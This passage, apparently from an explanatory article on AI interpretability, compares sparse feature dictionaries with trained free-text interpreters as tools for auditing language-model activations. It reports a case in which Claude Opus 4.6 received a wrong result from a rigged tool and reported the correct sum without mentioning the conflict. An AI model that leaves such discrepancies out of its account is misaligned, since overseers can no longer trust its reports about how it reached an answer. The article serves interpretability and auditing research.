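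For the volcano question, a developer would get an answer about the user's age and a short list of features the answer could have been based on. If the list contained only "volcanoes" and "informal writing", the developer would have reason to doubt a confident answer of "child". The system can still miss anything its dictionary lacks, and Huang and colleagues found that the narrow vocabulary hurt performance on some complex tasks. The labels could also mislead a reader, as "Jeff" and "Luis" might.

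### Choosing between them

A dictionary takes little compute to run once researchers have trained it, and the same activations always produce the same list of features. An auditor can reuse it on thousands of conversations and trace an answer to particular features. It is also less able to make things up, because it only multiplies and adds the activations and discards negative results. A trained interpreter's answers can include its own inferences, and researchers can't tell which part of the activations an answer came from. But it may be able to read information that the model stores in ways too complicated for a dictionary to capture.

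Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' free-text system writes about 500 tokens to describe each token, so it is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Dictionaries and simple classifiers can cover far more text. Simple classifiers also work well when the question is known in advance. Bauer and colleagues could match the classifiers by training oracles on specific tasks, but never clearly beat them.

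Researchers can use an interpreter to suggest an explanation and a dictionary to test it. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a rigged calculation tool. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The free-text descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The researchers then traced the answer through dictionary features and found that one for numbers ending in 91, active while the model was still reading the question, outweighed the feature for the tool's result.
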